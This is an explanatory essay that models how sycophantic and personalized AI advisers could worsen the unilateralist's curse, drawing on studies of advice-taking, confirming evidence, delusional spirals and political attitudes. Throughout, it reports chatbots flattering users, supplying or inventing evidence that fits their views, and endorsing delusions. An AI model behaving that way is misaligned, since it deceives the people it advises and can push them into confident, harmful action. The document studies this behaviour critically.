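# Sycophantic and personalized AI advisers and the overconfidence of people inclined to act alone

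## The unilateralist's curse and AI advisers that agree with their users

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group of well-meaning people to take harmful steps too often when any one member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with an imagined case. Each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight, and each weighs the benefits and harms separately. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

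A government in that position might now ask an AI system first. By 2026 ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, and people were consulting such systems about money, medicine, law and work, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Political leaders do it too. In December 2025 Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a TIME report quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). An official who was present told TIME that Grok predicted many would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, though the account does not establish that the answer influenced the order. In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung drew criticism for publicly sharing a reply from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a political dispute. His office said he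 had used Gemini to verify legal facts and not to make government decisions, according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears that AI will give leaders their own assumptions back with an air of objectivity.

AI advisers could affect the curse in different ways if each of the twenty nations consulted one before deciding. A well-informed adviser that they all share might draw their estimates together. An adviser that agrees with each user might leave the most optimistic nation as optimistic as before, or make it more so. A shared adviser that is too optimistic might mislead all twenty at once. Researchers have measured how readily AI systems agree with people, how confident people become after a conversation, and what they then choose. They have not measured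 the curse itself, so any conclusion about it from their results is an inference.

### The model

In Bostrom and colleagues' simplified model, N people are considering the same step, which has a true value V for everybody. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate equals V plus an independent random error. Each person acts if their estimate is above their *action threshold*, which is zero in this model.

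Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the step is harmful, so that V is below zero, a person wrongly acts only when their error is larger than −V, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V). The person holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

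1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a step has V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures the *scatter* of the estimates, or how widely they spread around the truth. A single person then takes the harmful step with probability 0.159, or about one time in six. Four people all hold back with probability 0.841^4, or about 0.50, so the chance that at least one of them takes the step is also about 0.50. For ten people it is 0.82, and for the twenty nations it is 0.97.

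Nobody in this example is selfish or biased, and each person is as likely to guess too low as too high. If the group averaged its estimates, the average would tend to land closer to the step's true value of −1 as more people joined, which is the usual argument for trusting crowds. But here the highest estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows. On average, it is about 0.03 among four people and about 0.87 among twenty. Auctions have the same structure. The winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. Bidders want a bargain, whereas the people in the model want what is good for everyone, but their good motives don't prevent the same error.

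A general tendency towards optimism would make matters worse, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) distinguish it from the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper. A person whose estimates run too high may take bad steps even when nobody else is involved. The curse requires only that people's estimates vary and that several of them have the power to act. It can also work in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because the person with the most pessimistic estimate can block it, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto.

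The paper's clearest real example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, but virtually nobody had before 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The caution margin and the principle of conformity

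Someone who understands the situation can allow for it. Experienced bidders lower their bids because they know that winning suggests they guessed too high. A person deciding whether to act alone can reason similarly. Their decision matters only if everybody else declines, so they should assume that everybody else has declined and ask what acting is worth in that case. The others' reluctance is evidence against acting, even if the group has never spoken. This reasoning leads to a *caution margin*, an action threshold set above zero to allow for the chance that one is the most optimistic of the group.

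Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the margin should be, assuming that the true values of possible steps and the errors in people's estimates both follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and that everyone uses the same threshold. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Four people who adopt it will take a step worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time, compared with half the time without the margin. They will also sometimes miss a good step. A step worth +1 is almost certain to go ahead without the margin, but has about a 94 per cent chance with it.

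These thresholds depend on everyone knowing how many people could act and how noisy their estimates are. Members of real groups also share some information, so their errors are correlated. The 2013 working paper says that allowing for this requires a far more complicated model, and it expresses doubt that people will often manage such calculations.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. Suppose several scientists each have a private hunch about whether publishing a risky paper would do good. If they all followed their hunches, a scientist with a favourable one could infer from the others' silence that their hunches were unfavourable, and should stay silent too (given at least three scientists with equally reliable hunches). But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent regardless, silence carries no information, and the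 scientist's own hunch is again the best guide. The post's solution is for each scientist to act on a favourable hunch only some of the time. With fifteen scientists whose hunches are right 75 per cent of the time, and who want to publish whenever good is likelier than harm, that probability is about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all acted on their hunches. The difference shows how much of the curse comes from people taking their own estimates at face value, but 43 per cent is still a poor record, and the post recommends a majority vote instead.

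Bostrom and colleagues turn the lesson into a rule, the *principle of conformity*. People who act for the common good, and who could each take or block a step alone, should become less likely to do so, until the group as a whole would no longer be expected to act (or block) too often. Bostrom and colleagues offer three ways to follow the rule. In collective deliberation, people share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, although they may still disagree afterwards, and in some cases the information is itself dangerous. Under the meta-rationality model, each person corrects their own estimate for the possibility that they are the outlier, which is where the caution margin applies. Under moral deference, summarized as "comply in action, defy in thought," people keep their opinions but leave the decision to a law, a vote or some other agreed procedure.

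### Sycophancy and personalization

An AI adviser becomes relevant when a person is forming an estimate or deciding how much to trust that estimate. Two of the adviser's properties matter most here, and they are easy to confuse.

The first is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Suppose a biologist has engineered mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, but nobody has run a field trial. The biologist writes to an AI adviser, "I've thought through the risks and a small release this spring is safe, don't you agree?" The adviser replies, "Yes, you've clearly been careful, and this could save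 thousands of lives," and doesn't mention that there has been no field trial.

This reply is sycophantic because the biologist's claim lacks evidence. If several good trials had found the release safe, the same "yes" would have been correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore first label the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, and then classify the reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count *inappropriate agreement* when the claim calls for correction or qualification and the system fails to challenge it, which can include saying nothing about the problem. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a different mistake.

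*Personalization* means fitting answers to a particular user by drawing on a profile, stored memory or earlier conversations, which the system may receive along with the new question. Suppose the biologist has often told the adviser about working to end malaria, and now asks only, "What should I consider before releasing a gene drive?" The adviser replies, "Since you work on malaria, start with the lives a release could save." An ecologist who has talked to the same system about endangered insects asks the same question and is told, "Given your work on conservation, start with what the local food web could lose." Both replies may be accurate, and neither user asked for agreement, but the two users get different first impressions of releasing a gene drive.

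An adviser can flatter someone it knows nothing about, because people often reveal in their question which answer they hope for. It can also personalize harmlessly, for example by remembering that the user prefers short answers. The comparison case for both sycophantic and personalized advisers is a *neutral adviser*, whose answer does not depend on what the user already favours. A neutral adviser can still be wrong, but it would make the same error for the biologist and the ecologist.

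Conlon and Schwardmann describe a common worry that sycophantic AI will push users towards more extreme versions of their *initial leaning*, meaning what they were inclined to do before consulting it. In a group where anyone can act alone, the user already most inclined to act matters most.

### When acting alone does good

All this assumes that the person who acts alone is making a mistake, which is often false. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those colleagues and respected the result, he would not have leaked the papers.

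Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, another LessWrong post, makes the point much more strongly. Its examples of beneficial lone actors include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Hornbein argues that many forces already hold such people back, including loyalty to friends, the habit of going along with the group, and punishments ranging from lost funding to execution, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add another. Hornbein thinks people already understand the risks of truly dangerous matters such as weapons technology well, and should argue about those specific harms.

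"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that Ellsberg's imagined vote might come out differently if it included the public, who had a stake in the war and no access to the documents. It accepts that the curse may have done net good in the past if people were otherwise too deferential, because the two faults can partly cancel out, and removing only one could make things worse. It suggests, however, that deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, so the curse now has less to offset it.

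The last reply seems the most important, and it makes the dispute partly a factual question about each field. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often contain the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm by passing it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. A market economy even depends on entrepreneurs who try what most people think is worthless. Armstrong would worry about the curse mainly with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such protection is missing. Some commenters under Hornbein's post similarly argue that a mistake with modern technology may be impossible to undo.

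An AI adviser that confirms an optimist's view therefore does harm only when the optimist is wrong. In the model with four people and a step worth +1, the person with the highest estimate is right to act, and an adviser that talked everyone out of it would do harm. Encouragement might equally have helped Ellsberg through a justified leak or helped Austin import the rabbits. An adviser that encourages everyone who asks would not have helped either man tell whether he was right to act.

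## How advice changes the chance that someone acts

Advice can raise or lower everyone's estimates at once, and it can bring those estimates closer together or push them further apart. Either effect changes the chance that at least one person acts. The model below adds an adviser to Bostrom and colleagues' model to compare the two effects. It is an unpublished illustration of how the effects work, and its numbers don't estimate their size in practice.

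### Adding an adviser to the model

Each person still starts with an estimate of V + d, the true value plus their own error. The person then asks an adviser, which reports

V + c + s·d.

The letter c stands for a *shared error*, which the adviser passes to all its users in the same direction. The letter s stands for how far the adviser echoes each user's own error. When s is 0, the adviser is neutral and all users hear the same answer. When s is 1 and there is no shared error, each user hears their own estimate repeated.

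The person gives the report a weight of w, keeps a weight of 1 − w on the original estimate, and ends up with

(1 − w)(V + d) + w(V + c + s·d) = V + (1 − w + ws)·d + wc.

Advice therefore multiplies each person's error by 1 − w + ws, which changes the scatter, and moves everybody's estimate by wc.

Suppose releasing the biologist's mosquitoes would be worth −1, but the biologist estimates +0.5, an error of 1.5. A neutral adviser, which shares none of this error, reports −1. If the biologist gives both numbers equal weight (w = 0.5), the new estimate is −0.25, and the biologist doesn't release them. An adviser that shares half the error (s = 0.5) reports −0.25. The average is then +0.125, so the biologist releases the mosquitoes even though the adviser's estimate was negative.

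Psychologists' standard way to measure w is to ask people for a number, show them an adviser's number and let them revise their own. The weight is the change people make, divided by the change they would have made by accepting the advice in full. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description didn't indicate quality, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

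The figures for AI advice are similar. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a hypothetical pension portfolio, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and then chose again. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 per cent of the gap between the recommendations. That average includes the fifth of participants who changed nothing; those who revised their choice generally moved about halfway to the recommendation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people took part in a forecasting experiment. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast, leaving about two-thirds for the two systems together. A weight of 0.5 on advice is therefore a reasonable round number, though perhaps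 a little high.

If people act whenever their final estimate is above zero, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

1 − F((−V − wc) / (1 − w + ws))^N,

where F is the same distribution of errors as before. The table uses a harmful step with V = −1, errors with a standard deviation of 1, and w = 0.5.

| Adviser | s | c | Final estimate | Chance that someone acts, 4 people | Chance that someone acts, 20 people |
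|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −1 + d | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | −1 + 0.5d | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Full echo | 1 | 0 | −1 + d | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Exaggerated echo | 1.5 | 0 | −1 + 1.25d | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Neutral, with a shared error | 0 | +1 | −0.5 + 0.5d | 0.50 | 0.97 |

An accurate neutral adviser halves everyone's error, so a person acts only if they initially overestimate the step by more than 2, rather than more than 1. This lowers the chance that at least one of four people acts to 0.09. If people gave the advice a weight of only 0.37, the chance would be 0.21, which is still less than half of what it was without advice.

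### Restoring scatter and widening it

The full echo leaves the chance at 0.50, the same as with no adviser, however much weight people give it, because averaging a number with itself doesn't change it. But it keeps all the scatter that a neutral adviser would have removed. A partial echo keeps some of that scatter. With s = 0.5, the chance for four people is 0.32.

The adviser widens the scatter beyond its original level only if it goes further than the user did, with s above 1. Ordinary agreement doesn't do this. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, call an answer sycophantic if it lies closer to the user's belief than the AI model's own estimate does. An adviser that moves its answer all the way to the user's belief has an s of 1. The exaggerated echo in the table goes beyond that. It tells a user who overestimates the step by 1 that the true figure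 is higher still, and a user who underestimates the step that it is lower still.

An answer can also lean away from the user's view, with s below 0. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company wants its AI system to look as reliable on every topic as advertised. Well-informed answers tend to differ more from what users expect, so if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by pushing answers away from the user's belief. Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. In the model here, an adviser that leaned moderately against its users would reduce the scatter even more than a neutral one.

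Conlon and Schwardmann provide some evidence on whether real sycophancy restores differences or widens them. They asked participants which way they were leaning on a decision, let some of them chat with an AI system, and recorded everyone's choices. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. An ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. One instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The added sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing but did not make the gap wider than it was without a chat.

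If the errors of the four people in the model shrank by the same proportions, the chance that someone acts would be about 0.35 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.48 with the more sycophantic one, compared with 0.50 without either. These estimates are rough because they assume that people moved towards the truth, although most of the tasks had no correct answer, and that the most optimistic person moved in the same proportion as everyone else.

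The last row of the table also gives 0.50, but for a different reason. With a shared error of +1, the adviser tells everybody that the step is worth exactly zero. Each person's estimate moves halfway to zero and keeps its sign, so the same people act as before. A larger shared error makes the adviser worse than none, raising the chance to 0.77 at c = 1.5. The scatter of the estimates is still half of what it was without advice, as it is with an accurate neutral adviser. An experiment that measured only whether people's estimates had come closer together could not distinguish the accurate adviser, which reduces the chance of a harmful step to 0.09, from the adviser with a shared error of +1, which leaves it at 0.50.

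### Agreement and the caution margin

Experiments usually measure sycophancy as how far an adviser pushes users in the direction they already lean. That differs from echoing the user's error, which is measured from the truth rather than from zero. For example, a person who puts the harmful step at −0.1 leans slightly against it but has still overestimated it by 0.9. The exaggerated echo gives +0.35, and the person ends up at +0.125 and acts. The adviser has told someone who doubted the step that it is a good idea, which contradicts their initial leaning. The figure of 0.61 in the table is therefore weak evidence about the sycophancy that experiments have studied.

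Suppose instead that the adviser adds no information and only pushes each person's estimate further from zero in the direction it already leans. If people act whenever their estimate is above zero, the same people act as would have acted without the advice. The chance that someone acts therefore stays at 0.50, however strong the push is.

Such a push can do harm when people have a caution margin. With the threshold of 1 recommended earlier for four people, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is 9 per cent. In another 41 per cent of cases, the most optimistic person's estimate lies between 0 and 1, so that person thinks the step would do good but does not take it, only because of the margin. If an agreeable adviser multiplies positive estimates by 1.5, anyone who started above 0.67 passes the threshold, and the chance that someone acts doubles to about 18 per cent.

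The form of the push also matters. In an appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann model an AI adviser that adds a fixed amount to its honest evidence, in the direction the user already leans. If a fixed push raised every positive estimate by 0.5, the chance that someone acts would be 0.24. If it raised them by 1, it would cancel the whole caution margin and return the chance to 0.50. In their model, however, users who know how much flattery to expect subtract it, so only unexpected flattery changes what they do. A person who instead takes praise at face value can lose their caution margin.

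An adviser can also weaken the margin without changing the estimate. The right margin depends on how unreliable people think their estimates are, and confirmation can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026) found this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a task where people had to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. Someone who became more certain and lowered their threshold from 1 to 0.5 would be as likely to act as someone whose estimate had risen by 0.5. The model has no separate variable for certainty.

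These effects depend on what the adviser agrees with. If the biologist writes, "I think this release would save lives," an agreeable reply supports the release. If the biologist writes, "I think it would save lives, but nobody else who could do this has done it, so I'm inclined to wait," an agreeable reply might support waiting, and so could strengthen the margin. The danger is greatest when a person shares their opinion of the step but not their reasons for holding back.

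The push also helps when the step is good. A step worth +0.5 has a 77 per cent chance of going ahead when four people use a threshold of 1, and the same multiplication by 1.5 raises this to about 90 per cent. Accurate neutral advice lowers the chance if people keep the same threshold. Fewer of their estimates then stray far enough above the true value of +0.5 to exceed 1, so the chance falls from 77 to 50 per cent. The threshold of 1 was right for the original scatter, but people whose estimates are less scattered need a lower one.

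### The pessimist who can block a good step

When a step needs everyone's consent, the same formula applies with the sign reversed. Suppose a treaty worth +1 takes effect only if four governments all ratify it, and each refuses if it estimates the treaty's value to be below zero. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 0.50 without an adviser, 0.09 with a neutral adviser and 0.50 with a full echo.

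Here the caution margin works in reverse, so a government that knows it may be the most pessimistic of the four should refuse only if its estimate is well below zero. With a threshold of −1, the chance of a wrongful refusal is 0.09. If an adviser agrees with each government's doubts, and so multiplies negative estimates by 1.5, that chance rises to 0.18. An agreeable adviser therefore does not generally make action more likely. It reinforces the judgment of whoever decides the outcome, the most optimistic person in one case and the most pessimistic in the other.

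This symmetry does not hold for a shared error. If a neutral adviser overestimates the treaty's value by 1 for all four governments, the chance of a wrongful refusal without a margin drops to about 0.5 per cent. The same optimism cancels the benefit of neutral advice when anyone can act alone, but it helps a good treaty pass when anyone can block it. It would also make a bad treaty more likely to pass.

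### What the model leaves out

Each person in the model consults the adviser once. Real users can return many times, and if they treat each answer as new evidence, the effects build up. Three rounds with the exaggerated echo would nearly double everyone's error and raise the chance that someone in a group of four acts from 0.61 to 0.77. With an accurate neutral adviser, three rounds would make a harmful step almost impossible.

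*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models long conversations more realistically. In its simulations, a perfectly rational user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood, then states an opinion and receives a piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds. If the chatbot always chooses or invents the evidence that best supports the stated opinion, and the user assumes that it is impartial, half of the users become at least 99 per cent confident in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues treat this as the level of confidence at which someone might act dangerously. Users who know that the chatbot might be sycophantic reach that level much less often, but when the sycophancy is moderate they still reach it more often than they would with an impartial chatbot. Repetition can therefore lead an undecided person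 to say yes with confidence, which a single push in the earlier model cannot do.

In the model, everyone also has the same adviser and gives its advice the same weight. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) found that averaging best described how most of their 89 participants used a machine's recommendations, but they warn that an average weight can hide very different habits. Suppose that each person is equally likely to ignore accurate neutral advice or to accept it completely. The average weight is still 0.5, but the chance that one of the four acts rises from 0.09 to 0.28, because those who ignore the advice keep their full error.

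Who doesn't consult the adviser matters even more. If one of the four, chosen at random, never consults it, the chance that someone acts is 0.21. If that person is always the most optimistic, the chance is 0.50, and advising the other three has not lowered it. The result could be similar if people chose between advisers and the most optimistic looked for one that agreed with them. On average, though, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were slightly less willing to use the more sycophantic chatbot again than the ordinary one.

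The people in the model never learn what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. That would remove the curse, although real people rarely start from the same beliefs. If all four people have consulted the same adviser, their agreement is partly one answer repeated four times, and anybody who counts it as four independent opinions will be too confident. People who cannot ask each other may also ask the adviser what the others would say. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a rule that people act only if they judge that most of those able to take the step would vote for it, and advice can change that judgment. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chat moved opposite-leaning participants' guesses about other people's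 choices 0.11 standard deviations closer together.

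## The view that agreeable advisers confirm the optimist

Several groups of researchers argue that agreeable AI systems make people surer of their opinions without making them better informed. They worry about the supporting evidence these systems offer as well as the flattery. A user can dismiss "great idea" as politeness, but facts and examples in favour of the idea look like a good reason for more confidence. They can mislead someone who follows the evidence carefully as easily as someone who enjoys praise.

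In the unilateralist's curse, the argument goes, the person who most favours acting tells an adviser so, hears more reasons to act, and loses the doubt that had held them back. This is an inference from research on number puzzles, simulated conversations, political opinions and personal quarrels.

### Evidence that fits the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths trace the problem to where an adviser's evidence comes from. Someone trying to understand how the world works forms a hypothesis, h\*, and tells an AI system about it. The system replies with a piece of data, d, such as an example or a research finding. An unbiased system ignores h\* and draws d from

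p(d | true process),

which is how probable each piece of data is given how the world really works. A sycophantic system draws d from

p(d | h\*),

which is how probable each piece of data would be if the user were right. The user assumes that the system is unbiased and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. After n pieces of data, the user's belief in any hypothesis h is proportional to

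p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h),

where p(h) is the belief the user started with. As the data accumulate, the hypothesis that predicts them best comes to dominate. If the data come from the true process, that is the hypothesis closest to the truth. If they come from p(d | h\*), it is h\* itself, whether or not h\* is true.

Suppose the biologist's mosquito release is harmful, and only a quarter of the relevant findings are reassuring. If it were safe, three-quarters would be. The biologist starts out 60 per cent confident that it is safe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each reassuring finding multiplies those odds by 3, and each worrying one divides them by 3, which would be correct if the adviser chose findings without bias, as the biologist assumes. An unbiased adviser would typically supply one reassuring finding and three worrying ones, lowering the biologist's confidence to 14 per cent. An agreeable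 adviser would typically supply three reassuring findings and one worrying one, raising it to 93 per cent. After eight findings in the same proportions, it would be above 99 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations leave the average belief of a large population unchanged. Suppose many biologists all start 60 per cent confident that the release is safe, and 60 per cent of them tell the adviser that it is safe while 40 per cent say it is harmful. After one finding each, 55 per cent have heard something reassuring and are 82 per cent confident. The other 45 per cent have heard something worrying and are 33 per cent confident, so the average is still 60 per cent. If they keep talking to the adviser, and state each view in proportion to their current confidence in it, about 60 per cent end up convinced that the release is safe and 40 per cent that it is harmful, whichever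 is true.

An unchanged average is not reassuring when one person can act for everybody. Suppose four of these biologists could each release the mosquitoes, and each would do so on becoming 95 per cent confident. None of them would do so at the start. If their conversations with the agreeable adviser go on long enough, the chance that at least one releases them is about 98 per cent. With an unbiased adviser that draws fresh findings for each of them, it is about 14 per cent. The 95 per cent threshold acts as a margin of caution, but the agreeable adviser makes it much less effective. The example is extreme, however, because the adviser draws everything it reports from the user's hypothesis and the biologists have no other source of information.

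An adviser can respond this way without being told h\* explicitly. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines in which people typed narrow queries such as "caffeine health risks" instead of asking about caffeine's effects in general. People did not notice that their wording was one-sided, and the results strengthened what they already believed. Unlike a search engine, which can only select from what others have written, a chatbot can write new material to suit the question.

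### The experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess a rule that is too narrow, such as even numbers that go up by two, and then try sequences like 8-10-12 that fit their guess. Those sequences also fit many broader rules, so they cannot show that the guess is too narrow.

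In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the next two sequences depended on the researchers' instructions to the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
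|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The most important result is that people using a chatbot with no special instructions found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and they became more confident. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically but didn't tell it how to pick sequences, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences did more damage than a warm tone.

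The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The rule was found by 8.4 per cent of people with the confirming chatbot and 14.1 per cent with the contradicting one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots' effects on confidence differed by 30 points. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. About 70 per cent of the people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, yet that group's average confidence dropped by more than half the scale. For the curse, this loss of confidence may matter more than finding the answer, because someone who realizes they don't know whether a step is safe has a reason to wait.

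The findings on the default chatbot need to be read with caution. Batista and Griffiths suggest several explanations for its behaviour, including that it treated a stated hypothesis as a request for examples that fit. That would be a misunderstanding more than flattery, although the effect on the user is the same. About 16 per cent of the random-sequence group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group, which could distort the comparison. Participants also had nothing at stake and no earlier opinion about the rule. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker or stronger on political and social questions, where people hold firmer views but companies also train their systems more heavily to avoid offence.

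### How a rational user can spiral into a false belief

A longer conversation adds a feedback loop, because the user's opinion shapes the reply and the reply then shapes the user's opinion. Chandra and colleagues built their model to explain cases such as that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. They cite a count of almost 300 such cases.

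Each round of the model has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. A user who is 70 per cent confident of "yes" says "yes" 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the user's opinion, and invents a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
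4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by only 1.5, but twelve more replies on one side than the other would take an undecided person past 99 per cent confidence. False certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot even when π was 0.1. To check that the feedback loop mattered, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer of these trusting users than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π.

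Users in these simulations start undecided, but an optimist already leans one way. If the chatbot always agrees, small differences in initial belief lead to large differences in final belief. A user who starts 40 per cent confident in the falsehood ends up convinced of it 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for one who starts at 60 per cent and about 90 per cent for one who starts at 69 per cent.

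Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. Suppose a user doubts that vaccines are safe, and the day's news includes a study that finds no link with autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction. Chatbots of this kind misled fewer users than those that could invent facts, but more than an impartial one. The other was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so they had to judge its honesty as well as the question. Warnings helped most against a chatbot that agreed more than half the time, because users soon noticed the pattern and discounted what it told them.

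The two remedies combined less well than one might hope. Warned users were more vulnerable to the chatbot that selected true facts than to the one that also invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. Scientists and officials may check each claim an adviser makes, but if every claim is accurate, these checks will not reveal what the adviser left out.

Some of the model's assumptions make a spiral more likely. The user's only source of information is the chatbot, whereas someone considering a gene drive has colleagues, journals and regulators. The facts in the model are also weak evidence, and Chandra and colleagues say they chose the numbers arbitrarily, although the general pattern does not depend on them. They argue that if an ideally rational user is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. But ordinary people also ignore much of the advice they receive, as a fifth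 of the employees in the South Korean pension experiment did, and replies that a person ignores cannot cause a spiral.

Records of real conversations suggest that the loop exists. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages between chatbots and people who had developed delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages, and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. An earlier analysis of the same conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), found that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions of dollars.

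These logs come from people who did become deluded, so they cannot show how often such delusions occur. A better statistical fit also does not prove that the chatbots caused them. Delusions are probably rare, but under the unilateralist's curse a rare error can still be dangerous. If each of twenty people who could take a harmful step had an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming falsely certain that it was good, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

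### Political opinions and certainty

Changes were much smaller in experiments with ordinary people. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and question another's, and gave it no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test whether facts or validation changed people's minds.

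The chatbot instructed to agree raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The one instructed to disagree lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot told to agree can make people's political opinions more extreme and more certain, but they give less reason to think that an ordinary chatbot had the same effect.

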